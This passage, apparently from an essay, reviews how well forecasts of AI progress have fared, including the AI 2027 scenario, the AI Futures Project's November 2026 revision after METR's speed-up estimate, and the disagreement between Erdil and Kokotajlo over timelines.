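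Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he predicted something between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a test can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly followers of an AI newsletter, who did well at forecasting benchmark results. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the result on one programming test (88% forecast, 81% actual) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). Although half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than workers at every task by 2030, the group underestimated the yearly revenue rate of the leading AI companies, forecasting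 $16 billion when the actual rate was about $30 billion.

Company leaders erred in the other direction. Todd finds that their forecasts would have been fairly good if "in six months" were read as six to eighteen months. A stricter count, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), found that only one of five well-known predictions, the one about the mathematics medal, had come true on time. The failures include Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would soon write 90% of code. Anthropic put the share of its own code at 80% in May 2026, so Amodei's prediction missed its date but was not absurd. Whether such forecasts count as good depends on how precise the timing must be.

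Extending a trend has worked about as well as anything. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the current trend. In another example, from October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended a trend line to predict that AI would match superforecasters' forecasting skill in late 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that when the institute surveyed people a few months later, the median dates for AI beating superforecasters were 2028 among superforecasters themselves, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

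In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably caught up with human forecasters (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. It sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair.

We can't use these results to decide whose date for the singularity to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected machines to outdo all workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether that progress will lead to superintelligence. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect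 on output or employment by now.

### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. Revenue was higher than predicted. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion that month.

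The scenario's predictions were far too high on other measures. Earlier in 2026, the project itself estimated that AI was contributing only 17% as much to speeding up research as the scenario had predicted for that point. Naam looks at the length of task that AI inside AI companies can complete 80% of the time, and finds the scenario's figure more than a hundred times too high for both OpenAI and Google.

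The project's dates have also moved back and forth. In its December 2025 model, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2029. About three months later, the AI Futures Project reported that his median had moved to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) made only slight changes, and its authors felt "somewhat more confident" because their model and evidence had improved.

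Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues changed their minds. They inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now put AI's effect on the pace of research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them expect a superhuman AI researcher, one good enough to replace a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

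The forecasters deserve credit for publishing the 4% and changing their forecast within days. But a surprise of this size should reduce confidence in the model. Suppose you were 80% sure that the August model was sound, and thought a speed-up this large had a 30% chance if it wasn't. After seeing the speed-up, you should be only about 35% sure. The forecasters looked for an explanation of their error but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

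One of their new estimates still relies on the old model. They kept only the model's simulated futures in which AI's speed-up reached the observed level by November 2026, and these gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods use data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates are too early.

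The model had critics before this. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* had earlier admitted a few mistakes but rejected most of the objections. The surprise in November supports the doubt, held by critics who thought the dates too early, that anyone could calculate such dates reliably, but it doesn't vindicate their view of the dates, since the error was in the other direction.

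Forecasts for the next year or so can also be too high, and progress in 2025 was slower than some had feared. That August, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that some arguments had made very fast progress that year seem plausible, perhaps enough for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August, but this hadn't happened. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would reach 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March that looked much too cautious, and by November the best models could complete tasks of roughly 40 hours, which was faster progress than most forecasters had thought likely.

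### From faster research to superintelligence

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, is more sceptical about the second. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which could be slow to collect. METR studied AI research at one company, so its findings don't bear on this concern. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the speed-up.

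Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep speeding up its own research for a long time with roughly the same computers and data. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that it could.

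The dates 2027 and 2040 concern different events, so the two forecasts are closer than they look. A company could have superhuman AI researchers in 2027 while people still do most of the world's plumbing in 2039. Both men also estimated the chance of such an explosion before 2029, but their probabilities are close enough that the outcome won't settle much. If there is no explosion by then, an observer who had trusted them equally should favour Erdil by only about 1.6 to 1, because he gave that result an 80% chance and Kokotajlo gave it just under 50%.

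Their predictions for 2027 are a sharper test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

### Forecasts that depend on policy

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also try to prevent this outcome by urging companies to pause or slow development. If they succeed, the absence of such a researcher in 2027 won't show that the forecast was wrong. Similarly, many engineers warned before 2000 that computers would mishandle dates in the new century. Few serious failures followed, probably in large part because programmers had spent years fixing the software.

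The condition can make two people seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is then

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

Someone who says "60%, if nobody slows down" and someone who says "45%" may hold exactly the same view.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, treats AI's ability to answer conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chances of a stock market crash, as an open problem. People's answers are hard to score too, because only one party wins and the forecast for the other outcome can't be tested. Similarly, if governments or companies stepped in to slow AI development, the forecast for 2027 couldn't be scored as right or wrong. The missed date also shouldn't count as a success for Erdil, whose longer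 timeline doesn't depend on such intervention.

A condition like this can also become an excuse for a missed date. A forecaster could point to a company delaying one model by a few weeks, or a government requiring extra testing, and call it a substantial slowdown. To prevent this, forecasters would have to say beforehand how large a slowdown must be to cancel the forecast. They could also predict what should happen before any slowdown begins. If AI's effect on the speed of research fell back towards 1.2 in early 2027 while companies were still developing AI as fast as they could, that would count against the forecast whatever governments did later.
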